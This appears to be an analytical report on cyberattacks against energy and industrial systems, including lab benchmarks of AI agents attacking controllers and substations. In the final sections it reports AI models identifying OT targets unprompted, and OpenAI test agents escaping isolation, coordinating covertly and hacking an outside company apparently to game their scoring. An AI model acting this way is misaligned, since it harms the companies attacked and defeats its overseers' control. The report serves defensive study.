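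In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed another attack from the same day, the first of that day's attacks known to have stopped production. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how intruders shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The plant briefly stopped its combined production of electricity and heat, but no customer lost either.

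The operators started repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and restored the controllers from backups. Maintenance contractors were working at the site, so the company at first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. It reported the stoppage to CERT Polska only for information. CERT Polska's staff knew about the other attacks and investigated anyway. It took them more than three months to work out what had happened.

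The attackers had reached the heating plant from a wind farm. Both were connected to a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with many such sites, and a configuration error allowed devices at different sites to connect to one another. This matters for the argument that divided ownership protects a grid, because different companies owned the equipment, yet the network gave an intruder at one site a way into the other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, and says the same error was common in Poland and probably is in other countries.

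The remedy costs less than new transformers. CERT Polska advises companies to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet, to block connections between devices that have no reason to communicate, and to include these networks in security tests. It also asks them to report unexplained failures, because this one was almost recorded as a contractor's error.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and other equipment overlapped heavily with those of a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which American officials link to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. ESET and Dragos instead attribute the attack to Sandworm, with medium confidence. ESET relied largely on similarities in the destructive software, which CERT Polska considered too weak to identify its makers. CERT Polska left open whether Sandworm took part,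 so two Russian services could have been involved.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), which announced the August findings, calls the campaign the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector. AI had at most a minor role in it. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of the file-destroying script at the manufacturing company.

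### Britain, the United States and France in 2026

The British attack of July 2026 is known mostly from newspaper reports, which the government has only partly confirmed. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson confirmed an incident at a small-scale generator and said that "at no point was there a risk to the wider energy system". The government has not named the plant or blamed any country. The claims of a four-day shutdown and a link to Iran come from the *Telegraph*, which called the attack the most successful of its kind.

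The plant was offline for four days, longer than any outage in Ukraine's cyberattacks, but it may have lost little production. The *Financial Times* described it as a peaker plant, a generator that runs only when demand is high, and the *Telegraph* reported that many such plants run for a few hours a week. If this one normally ran for five hours a week, it would have lost about three hours of production in four days. Another generator could easily have filled the gap. A former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, whom Zorz quotes, said that four days might even be a quick recovery, depending on how much the attackers had damaged.

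Security specialists worry about a similar attack on many small plants at once. Britain has dozens of peaker plants, and they matter most on cold evenings, when the grid has the least spare capacity. If some of them used the same supplier or kind of remote connection, as the Polish sites did, one intrusion could perhaps stop several. Nobody has published how the attackers got into the British plant, so the likelihood of this is unknown.

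In the same month, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water utilities in the United States, after a warning about Iranian activity against American energy, water and government networks. Zorz gives the number of utilities but not the effect on their customers. The number suggests that attackers can reach dozens of small operators in one campaign, much as they did in Poland.

In October 2026 attackers disrupted refrigeration at French supermarkets. Nobody had confirmed that they used AI. The case has little to do with the power supply, but it shows that equipment is at risk even at companies that don't think of themselves as infrastructure.

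### The attacks compared

The table leaves out the American and French cases, which did not involve power systems.

| Attack | Access gained | Effect on supply | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | SCADA at three distribution companies | About 230,000 customers lost power | 1 to 6 hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Control system of one transmission substation | About a fifth of the city's consumption | About an hour | Staff restored supply by hand |
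| Ukraine, April 2022 | OT at a regional energy company | None, according to the government | None | Defenders stopped the attack |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | SCADA at one energy company | An outage of unpublished size | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Poland, December 2025, at least 30 wind and solar farms | OT at the sites' substations | None, but distribution companies lost remote control | No outage | Damaged devices needed repair or replacement |
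| Poland, December 2025, large heat and power plant | IT, possibly for nine months | None | No outage | Security software stopped the attack |
| Poland, December 2025, smaller heat and power plant | OT, by way of a wind farm | Turbine stopped, customers kept heat and power | Short | Operators reloaded backups |
| Britain, July 2026 | Unpublished | One small generator stopped | Four days, according to the *Telegraph* | Unpublished |

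The 2015 attack in Ukraine is the largest with published figures. It cut off 230,000 customers for up to six hours. The total was less than 1.38 million customer-hours (customers multiplied by hours without power), because many got their power back sooner. The 2016 attack cut off about 200 MW. The Iberian blackout, which was not caused by an attack, cut off nearly 160 times as much and lasted much longer.

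These cases support the claim about access more strongly than the other three claims behind a takeover. Intruders have reached the operational technology (OT) of many energy companies, sometimes at dozens of sites in one campaign. Once there, they could usually control the equipment. The effect on the public has been small every time. It has also been brief, mainly because people could go to the site, disable remote control and operate the equipment by hand.

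That last advantage may be shrinking. Ukraine's companies had crews who knew how to run substations by hand, but many Western companies have fewer such people per substation because remote control was supposed to replace them. A utility can hold a drill to find out, before an attack, how well it could run its substations by hand.

No attack in the table is known to have destroyed a large transformer or generator, but malware has done lasting damage in another industry. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, ruined roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant in about 2009 and 2010. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of that plant, and probably years of work. Stuxnet is good evidence that a state can break specific machines through their controllers, but weak evidence that it could do so across a national grid, where the machines differ from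 site to site and most have separate protection.

### How much a short list can prove

These small effects are only partly reassuring, because the list is limited to attacks that somebody noticed, recognised as attacks and made public. The attack on the smaller Polish plant nearly went unrecognised, even though the plant's turbine had stopped. If it had happened on a quiet day in another month, the contractors would probably have taken the blame. A table of outages also leaves out any intruders who are inside grid networks now but have not acted. Some may be waiting because access is more useful to a state in a war or a crisis than in normal times.

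The period is also short. No publicly confirmed cyberattack has blacked out an entire country in the eleven years since the first Ukrainian attack. If the chance of one were the same every year, p, and each year were independent, the chance of seeing none in eleven years would be (1 − p)^11. This stays above 5% as long as p is below about 24%. The clean record therefore rules out a rate of one successful attack every two or three years, but on its own it can't distinguish a yearly risk of 10% from one of 0.1%. That distinction has to rest mostly on the physics and the details of each failed attempt.

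The small effects might also reflect restraint. A state that can black out a neighbour may decide not to, because the victim could retaliate and the attack would reveal methods it wants to keep secret. This is a plausible explanation for Poland, a NATO member. CERT Polska believes the attackers could have interrupted generation at the wind farms, but they cut communications instead. They may have been sending a warning, or simply trying to wreck whatever equipment they could reach.

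Restraint is a much worse explanation for why Russian hackers did not cut power across Ukraine after February 2022. Russia was bombing power stations and substations, so it was plainly willing to leave Ukrainians without electricity. If its hackers could have blacked out the country, it is hard to see why they would have held back. Either the task was too difficult, in part because Ukraine's defenders had improved since 2015, or missiles worked better. Missiles also destroy transformers, and that damage remains after the attack ends.

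The investigators' reports show that the attackers also faced ordinary difficulties. In Kyiv, a mistake stopped the attack on the relays. In Poland, security software twice blocked the destruction of files at the large plant, and some of the attackers' attempts at the smaller plant failed because they had not learned enough about its equipment. More skill, more labour or better tools could reduce such problems. The attackers at the smaller plant spent about a week studying its network before they acted, and those at the larger one may have spent most of a year.

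## Laboratory tests of AI agents against industrial control systems

In the attacks on Ukraine and Poland, people chose the targets, studied the networks and dealt with whatever went wrong. Researchers have begun testing AI agents on the same kinds of work in laboratories. In some tests, the agent only has to produce a plan. In others, it must get through a mock network, use a real controller to push a simulated tank to a harmful level, or move a machine. The closer a test comes to physical equipment, the better the evidence it provides about whether equipment would carry out the agent's commands and what the physical effects would be. All of the tests give the agent some of the access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

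### Attack plans from supplied information

In October 2026 Frenos, an American company that sells security for industrial systems, published tests of ten unnamed AI models. Three of them produced workable attack plans in roughly 90% of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an Italian trade report, says that Frenos told the models about the target, the access they already had, the actions available and the objective. The models had to put the actions in an order that would work, without having to discover anything themselves. The researchers used a simulator to check whether the plan reached the objective.

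Press accounts give success rates that seem contradictory because they refer to different models. Frenos tested ten models, six of which were frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. Three of the frontier models succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts, and the other three in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The simple average for the six is about 57%. The other four models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. A headline such as Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* is therefore true of three of the ten models.

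The weaker models may have understood a fair amount despite this wide gap. Suppose a plan has ten steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90% of its plans (0.99 to the tenth power is about 0.90), while one that gets each step right 85% of the time completes only about 20%. A fairly small improvement in reliability could therefore turn a poor planner into a good one, so the low scores are not very reassuring.

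Frenos also distinguishes coverage, the share of attack routes that a model worked out at least once, from consistency, the share of its attempts that succeeded. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Coverage matters more than consistency if an attacker can safely try again, but less if a single failure would expose them.

Frenos counted 16,980 tests, but 13,884 of these were individual decisions. Only 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, and 576 were runs in the simulator. Yeni Şafak reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed privileges they did not have, and that Frenos did not claim they could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. A difference in ability is a simpler explanation for the gap between commercial and open-weight models than the differences in safeguards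 that the same article cites. Commercial models usually have more safeguards, yet the best of them produced more attack plans.

Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that a more capable set-up could have given the models more of an advantage. He may well be right, but Frenos did not test this. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. In May, Frenos (2026) had launched a free assessment to help operators prepare for Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and described it as a first step towards its simulated attack tests. In its favour, Frenos published the low scores as well as the high ones.

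### A substation made of software

*CritBench*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), tested how well AI agents could understand and operate digital substations, in which relays, breakers and measuring devices exchange messages over a network instead of sending signals over separate copper wires. The researchers gave five models 81 tasks. Thirty required the model to read a substation's configuration files, thirty to interpret recorded network traffic, and 21 to interact with a live device, for example by switching a breaker. The live device was a program that used the same communication protocols as real equipment. The researchers scored attempts to change the device's state by checking that state instead of relying on the agent's account.

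The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, completed 86.4% of all tasks, and the smallest, GPT-5 nano, completed 43.3%. On the live tasks, a great deal depended on the tools. The researchers ran the models once with little more than an ordinary command line, and once with a set of tools they had written to handle the substation protocols:

| Model | Live tasks completed with general tools | Live tasks completed with substation tools |
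|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

The five models' average rose from 41% to 79%. Much of the difficulty seems to have been communicating with the device rather than knowing which commands to send. A skilled person only has to write such tools once, and then even a mediocre agent can use them.

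Keppler and colleagues write that agents did badly at the most harmful live tasks and often tried to change values that the device only allowed them to read. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1 completing 98.1% of those tasks with the special tools, so the remark probably describes the weaker models or the runs without the tools.

A real attack on a digital substation could cause cascading blackouts or destroy high-voltage transformers, according to the CritBench paper, but the benchmark tests neither outcome. When a breaker "opened" in the tests, only a value in a program changed. No line lost power, no other relay reacted, and no operator noticed a problem and responded.

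### Getting through a mock network

In CritBench, the agent started within reach of the device. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how agents get that far, using cyber ranges, which are mock networks where people can try attacks safely. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) describes two of these ranges. One requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

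AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on both ranges in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the corporate range, in 3 of 10 attempts, but that it could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI cautions that this failure does not show the model was bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck in the part of the range that imitates ordinary office IT and so was never properly tested on the industrial part.

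A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on Cooling Tower precisely. If the April version also had ten attempts and both versions were equally capable, the chance that all three successes would come from the newer one is about one in ten. The newer version also did better on the corporate range, which makes a real improvement more likely. An attacker may be able to try more than once, so the exact success rate matters less to an operator than the fact that a model can now complete the attack.

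Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans ranges with monitoring and active defenders. But AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and it expects that a larger budget would have produced better results. Folkerts and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power produced roughly the same amount of extra progress on the ranges, with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker with more money could get further with the same model.

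These results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The estimate is based on short, self-contained problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, not on attacks against industrial equipment. But Mythos Preview got stuck on the IT part of Cooling Tower in April, so getting better at ordinary hacking can bring an agent closer to OT even if it gets no better at handling pumps or breakers.

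### Real controllers running simulated plants

A hardware-in-the-loop test uses real control devices to run a simulated physical process. The controller responds as it would in a plant, but nothing can overflow or burn. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether an agent that can reach a programmable logic controller (PLC) can also disrupt the process it controls and keep it disrupted.

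The researchers, most of them at Zhejiang University in China, connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to four simulated processes. Depending on the process, the PLC kept the level of a single tank steady, controlled a temperature, controlled a vessel's contents and temperature together, or managed four connected tanks. Each of five AI models made three attempts at every combination of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs.

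Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a limited view of the process as it ran. The agent did not know how the PLC communicated, which of the PLC's stored values affected the process or what program the PLC was running. It could take up to 100 actions within an hour. A run counted as a success only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 continuous seconds. The researchers judged this from separate recordings, so an agent's own claim of success did not count.

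Before testing any agent, they also ran each process for an hour without interference and confirmed that it never reached the harmful state by itself. They then confirmed that a script with full inside knowledge could cause that state, so they knew that any agent that failed had failed at a possible task.

Of the 240 runs, 98 stopped before the agent had read any valid data from the PLC. Another five stopped after the agent had read valid data but before it had changed a value that the process used. In the other 137, the agent changed such a value. The process stayed in an abnormal state for at least five seconds in 115 runs, and in the full harmful state for the required 30 seconds in 75 runs (31.3%).

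One model did much better than the rest:

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | PLC and process combinations with at least one success, out of 16 | Combinations with three successes, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 (79.2%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31.3%) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (18.8%) | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (16.7%) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10.4%) | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 accounted for half of the successes. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs, about 19%. When GPT-5.5 succeeded, it usually needed fewer than 50 of its 100 actions. But it succeeded in all three attempts at only nine of the sixteen combinations, so even the best agent did not succeed reliably at every attack.

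Most of the early failures happened on two of the four PLCs. The agents obtained valid data in only 24 of 120 runs on these two, compared with 118 of 120 on the others. All 24 successful runs came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On one of the difficult PLCs, every agent found the right service, but few could work out how to communicate with it. On the other, most agents never found the service.

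Zhou and colleagues advise against relying on an unfamiliar controller for protection, and an additional experiment supports them. They ran the same four processes on a software PLC with one widely used protocol, and the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs. The agents went on to hold the harmful state in half of those runs, compared with 55% of the runs on real PLCs in which they had also changed a relevant value. The unfamiliar protocols delayed the agents at the start but gave no protection once an agent had learned to use them. Somebody could also write tools for those protocols, as the Karlsruhe researchers did for substations.

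### Why a successful command often failed to hold the process

In 62 runs the PLC accepted a change to a value that the process used, but the agent still failed. Outside a laboratory, someone might have counted many of these runs as successful attacks, because the PLC had accepted an intruder's command.

The main obstacle was the controller's own loop, which kept correcting the process. If an agent changes one value in a PLC, the program may overwrite it on the next cycle or cancel its effect by adjusting something else. Similarly, if someone brings an extra heater into a room with a thermostat, the thermostat turns the boiler down and the temperature hardly changes.

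Safety protection made the harmful state even harder to hold. In the temperature process, the agent had to keep the temperature above 130°C, but a safety trip above 135°C forced the process to cool, so overshooting reversed the agent's progress. Across this process and the heated-vessel process, 65 of the 70 runs that changed a relevant value made the process abnormal for five seconds, but only 39 held the full harmful state for 30 seconds.

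The four connected tanks were the hardest. The agent had to keep one tank above 85% full and another between 45% and 60%, but water moving through the system affected several tanks at once. Of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value, 11 succeeded, compared with 25 of 34 for the single tank.

Lack of knowledge about the industrial process has long limited attackers (Help Net Security, *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, 2026). In PLCBench, the better agents gained some of this knowledge by changing a value, watching the process and trying again. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other models succeeded in 37 of 97.

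The agents succeeded more often when they had more detailed readings from the process. When Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs with such readings, successes rose from 38 to 57. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. In a real plant, an intruder who can read the operators' screens would have readings of this kind, and probably better ones.

The 31.3% figure measures how often a process was held in a state its designers did not want, which is different from how often damage occurred. The single tank's state counted as harmful from 85% full, while the strongest protective response began at 90%. That gap is a real weakness in the program, but a tank that is 86% full for half a minute has not overflowed.

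Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents already had network access to the PLC and that the researchers had deliberately left its values open to change. They did not test equipment damage, effects on a whole plant, the response of human operators or any of the defences they recommend. An operator who saw the level rising might have stopped the pump by hand, though perhaps not with only 30 seconds' warning.

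None of the four processes was a power grid, where a simple outage would be easier to cause. A tank returns to its normal level unless somebody keeps interfering, but an open circuit breaker stays open until something closes it. An agent therefore needs only one accepted command to disconnect a line, not 30 seconds of careful control. PLCBench is more relevant to lasting damage, and to the boilers, turbines and cooling systems inside power stations, where controllers constantly correct the process. Even lasting damage does not always require such control. The Aurora researchers destroyed a generator by opening and closing a breaker a few times at the wrong moments.

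### Tests that reached real equipment

Forescout, an American security company, tested in September 2026 whether AI could adapt known attack programs to real PLCs they weren't written for. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that it could, and that the results included disabling a controller and running the researchers' own code on one. But the work needed a lot of help from the researchers and cost more than $500 in model usage fees, which TechRadar considers impractical for criminals.

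The $500 cost is a weak reason for that conclusion, because it would hardly deter a criminal who expects a large ransom. The need for expert help is a much better reason, because few people understand the inside of a PLC, and a gang that already employs one of them has less need of the AI. Forescout's agent also damaged a controller by mistake. An attacker trying to stay hidden or hold a plant to ransom would not want that. The plant's owner faces a different danger, because an agent can do harm that even the person who sent it did not intend.

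Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting company with a large cybersecurity business, published a broader test on 6 October. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The company used two models from leading developers, which it declined to name, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek trade report. The company gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no source code or engineering documents.

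The models met all eight of the company's objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the edge of the network to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it within minutes. This was a fully physical effect, unlike anything in CritBench or PLCBench, but moving an arm in a laboratory is far from disabling a factory.

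People approved every step that exploited a weakness or could have had a physical effect. This probably added little to the models' skill, but it may have prevented accidents like Forescout's. The score of eight out of eight is also a count of objectives, not attempts, and some protections worked in individual runs. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Firewalls, separation between parts of the network and security software on individual computers slowed the models or blocked some of their actions, but the models often found another way.

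Sixteen minutes is far shorter than the week or so that the attackers at the smaller Polish plant spent studying its network. The comparison is not quite fair, because those attackers were working in a live plant where someone might notice them. Even so, a company that relies on a person to read an alert, call a colleague and agree on a response would have trouble keeping up. Automatic defences can avoid this delay, as the security software at the larger Polish plant showed.

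One model took over the operators' display. It also found that a single SCADA computer already had working connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified, and noted that it could send them commands while it made "the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model only inferred this ability and was not shown deceiving an operator with false measurements. The difference matters because operators would notice a takeover of their whole screen at once. A display that looks normal while the plant is in trouble is much more dangerous, as the frozen alarms in Ohio showed in 2003.

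The test involved grid equipment only once. A model found a protection relay on the network, identified it as critical to safety and worked out how it might gain some control over the relay. Help Net Security describes gaining control only as a possibility.

Eurasia Review adds that the company chose both the objectives and the environment, and that other researchers would have to repeat the test to show how widely the results apply. These are fair objections. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done, and this is the least surprising and most believable part of the account. The AI saved time and replaced some of the specialists. A factory that had changed its passwords would have been harder for either the models or the engineer to attack.

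### What defenders can take from the tests

PLCBench is useful to defenders because it records where each attack stopped. Of the 142 runs that obtained valid data from a PLC, 141 went on to make a change that the PLC accepted. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend restricting who can connect to a PLC and limiting which values each connection can change and when. They also want safety equipment that does not depend on values an intruder can alter. Operators should still be able to see detailed readings, but permission to see them should not automatically include permission to issue commands.

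The local setting that blocked the motor in Booz Allen's laboratory is ordinary engineering practice and works on the same principle as the manual switch on a substation breaker. It is cheap and doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But operators lose remote control too, so a utility can't leave every breaker set to manual.

Defenders can also use AI agents. Key4biz mentions using them to match equipment lists against known weaknesses and security alerts, provided that analysts check the conclusions. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, has tried AI on the defenders' side in an exercise based on a water plant. Frenos sells a service that builds a digital copy of a customer's network and searches the copy for ways in, without touching the real equipment.

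Claims for such services need careful reading. Frenos says it completed 154,000 simulations in 17 minutes and 7 seconds, or about 150 a second, and confirmed 18 routes to critical equipment. In the same announcement, it promises "hundreds of millions" a second. The two figures may count different things, but Frenos doesn't explain the difference there.

The tests suggest that defenders begin with an advantage. Agents did much better in CritBench when they had suitable tools and in PLCBench when they had better readings. An operator can give its own agent the network plans, control programs and years of records on the first day, while an intruder has to steal them or work them out. Fixing a weakness takes longer than finding it, because a utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can safely change a controller. Someone else's agent could find the same weakness in the meantime.

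## AI in real intrusions and AI agents that left their tests

Attackers have used AI models in real intrusions since at least 2025. In one case, a model picked out a water utility's control systems as a target, although nobody had told it to look for such systems. In July 2026, AI agents that should have stayed inside a test broke into an outside company. These cases are better evidence about access than the laboratory tests, because nobody had prepared the victims' networks for the AI, but investigators see much less of what happened than they do in a laboratory.

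### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder stole large amounts of data from Mexican government organisations. Help Net Security counts nine of them, and *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by the industrial security company Dragos, counts eleven. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the intrusions. They asked Dragos to help examine one victim, the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos published its findings on 6 May, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026).

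Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, while the GPT models processed the collected data and organised the results in Spanish.

The intruder entered the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about the network. Claude found a server that passes data between the utility's OT and its office computers and lets staff monitor and control industrial equipment. The intruder had said nothing about industrial systems, but Claude identified the server as a possible route into OT and rated it a valuable target. Claude then tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had entered the OT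 network.

AI mainly saved the intruder time. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program based on publicly known techniques and kept improving it as parts failed. A second program, which the intruder used to control infected computers, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut this kind of work from days or weeks to hours. Claude also identified the OT connection within hours of entering the office network. Dragos found no new attack methods and nothing designed specifically for industrial equipment.

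Recognising the server was probably not very difficult. Manufacturers publish manuals for industrial software, so anyone who looks up a program's name can learn that it controls pumps. But a thief after government data may never look it up. Claude surveyed the whole network and recognised what it found, so a utility can no longer count on an intruder's ignorance or lack of interest to protect its control systems.

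Dragos calls the result a "viable access pathway" to OT, which seems too strong for an attempt that failed at a password prompt, although a weaker password might have let the intruder through. How close this came to a serious incident depends on what the server could control and what other protection lay behind it.

The Monterrey case only partly supports Help Net Security's view that AI is starting to give attackers the engineering knowledge they have lacked. Claude knew what an industrial gateway was, but it never had the chance to show whether it knew which pumps to stop or what stopping them would do. Causing damage depends more on that second kind of knowledge. For example, an intruder who destroyed refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer, in an attack nobody has linked to AI, had to know how the machinery would fail.

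### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Many industries use S7 PLCs. The NSA's announcement (2026) lists energy generation and distribution among the sectors the attackers targeted.

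The agencies report that attackers were searching for American S7 controllers that were exposed to the internet and had outdated software or poor protection. The attackers used AI to write scripts for these controllers and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies describe all of this activity as ongoing.

The agencies infer that the attackers were "likely" carrying out long-term reconnaissance, improving their techniques and preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure. They say the consequences could include stopped processes, safety incidents and damaged equipment, but they do not tie any outage or damaged machine to the scripts.

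The agencies are less clear about whether the attackers have changed anything inside a controller. They list both reading and writing controller data among the attackers' techniques, but later describe the reading as preparation for "future write operations". If the attackers have already written data, real controllers outside a laboratory have accepted changes from AI-written software, which would support the claim about obedience as well as the one about access. If they have only read data, the case supports only the claim about access. Either way, AI-written software has gone further here than it did in Monterrey, because a PLC is part of OT.

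Outsiders can't easily check the warning because the agencies do not name the attackers, count the affected controllers or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have good reasons for keeping this secret. The five agencies that signed the warning may well have relied on the same evidence, so their signatures can't be counted as independent confirmations.

According to the agencies, AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time that attackers need. Experts interviewed for Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) said, more mildly, that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals, and that AI now makes it quicker and cheaper to exploit existing weaknesses. Forescout's laboratory test suggests that this help has limits, but the scripts in the August warning were probably an easier task. They relied on public information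 and on free software that can already communicate with Siemens controllers.

The simplest and most useful remedy is to take the controllers off the internet. The agencies also recommend updates, passwords and a list of every S7 controller a company owns. The list matters because contractors and service companies sometimes have remote access to the equipment, and the owner may not realise it is exposed. Unnoticed exposure is more likely at a small water plant or solar farm than in the control room of a national transmission company.

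### Tools that automate an intrusion

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned about agentic offensive frameworks, software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not give the number of incidents or name the federal agencies affected.

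A power company is a critical infrastructure organisation, so an intrusion into its billing system would count as one of these incidents. The mention of critical infrastructure therefore does not show that a framework has reached OT. CISA says the frameworks use the same techniques as before against the same weaknesses, but work faster and let attackers target more organisations at once.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough to examine almost anyone closely. A small wind farm may have been safe largely because no expert thought it worth a week's work.

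This could make it somewhat easier to cause a large effect on the grid. If each site produces 10 MW, an attacker has to stop 300 of them to remove 3 GW, mainland Europe's planning limit. The attackers in Poland reached at least 30. Finding and studying ten times as many is repetitive work that agents can speed up, particularly if the sites share a supplier or a network. The attacker would still have to stop all the sites at nearly the same moment, on a day when they were producing power. So far, nobody is known to have used agents this way.

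Even at one site, defenders can struggle to respond quickly enough. MeriTalk cites research by the software company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a working system offline can still take an hour. CISA therefore recommends deciding beforehand who has the authority to contain an attack, and practising the response. At a utility, that person might need permission to disconnect the office network from OT without first calling a meeting.

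Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects the frameworks to run into decoy systems and tripwires, because they currently work fast at the expense of stealth. An intruder that reads every file on a decoy server reveals the intrusion without harming anything. This advantage for defenders may not last, since nothing obvious prevents attackers from telling an agent to work more slowly.

### Agents that attacked on their own

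In the Mexican and American cases, people wanted to break in and used AI to help. The intrusion that drew the most public attention in 2026 began with a test. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of the test and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, according to Cyprus Mail's *Fight AI with AI, Thales CEO tells cybersecurity gathering* (2026).

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposedly isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

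The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. That delay is worrying whatever the target, because a developer cannot stop its agents from attacking a power company, for example, if it doesn't know they are doing it.

The agents reached an AI company's IT, and no account of the case mentions OT. They were apparently trying to get a better score, which gave them a reason to attack a company connected with their test but would ordinarily give them none to open a circuit breaker. A test of industrial hacking would be more dangerous in this respect, because an agent told to attack a mock substation might attack a real one if it had internet access by mistake and believed the real substation was part of the exercise. This is a good reason to keep such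 tests physically disconnected from outside networks.

Britain's AISI has counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, so at most about 16% of the runs included one. The count does not show how serious each action was. That rate is high enough that a utility should not rely on instructions to restrain an agent with access to its breakers. But these were tests, and nobody has reported that any of the actions reached a real company's operational technology.

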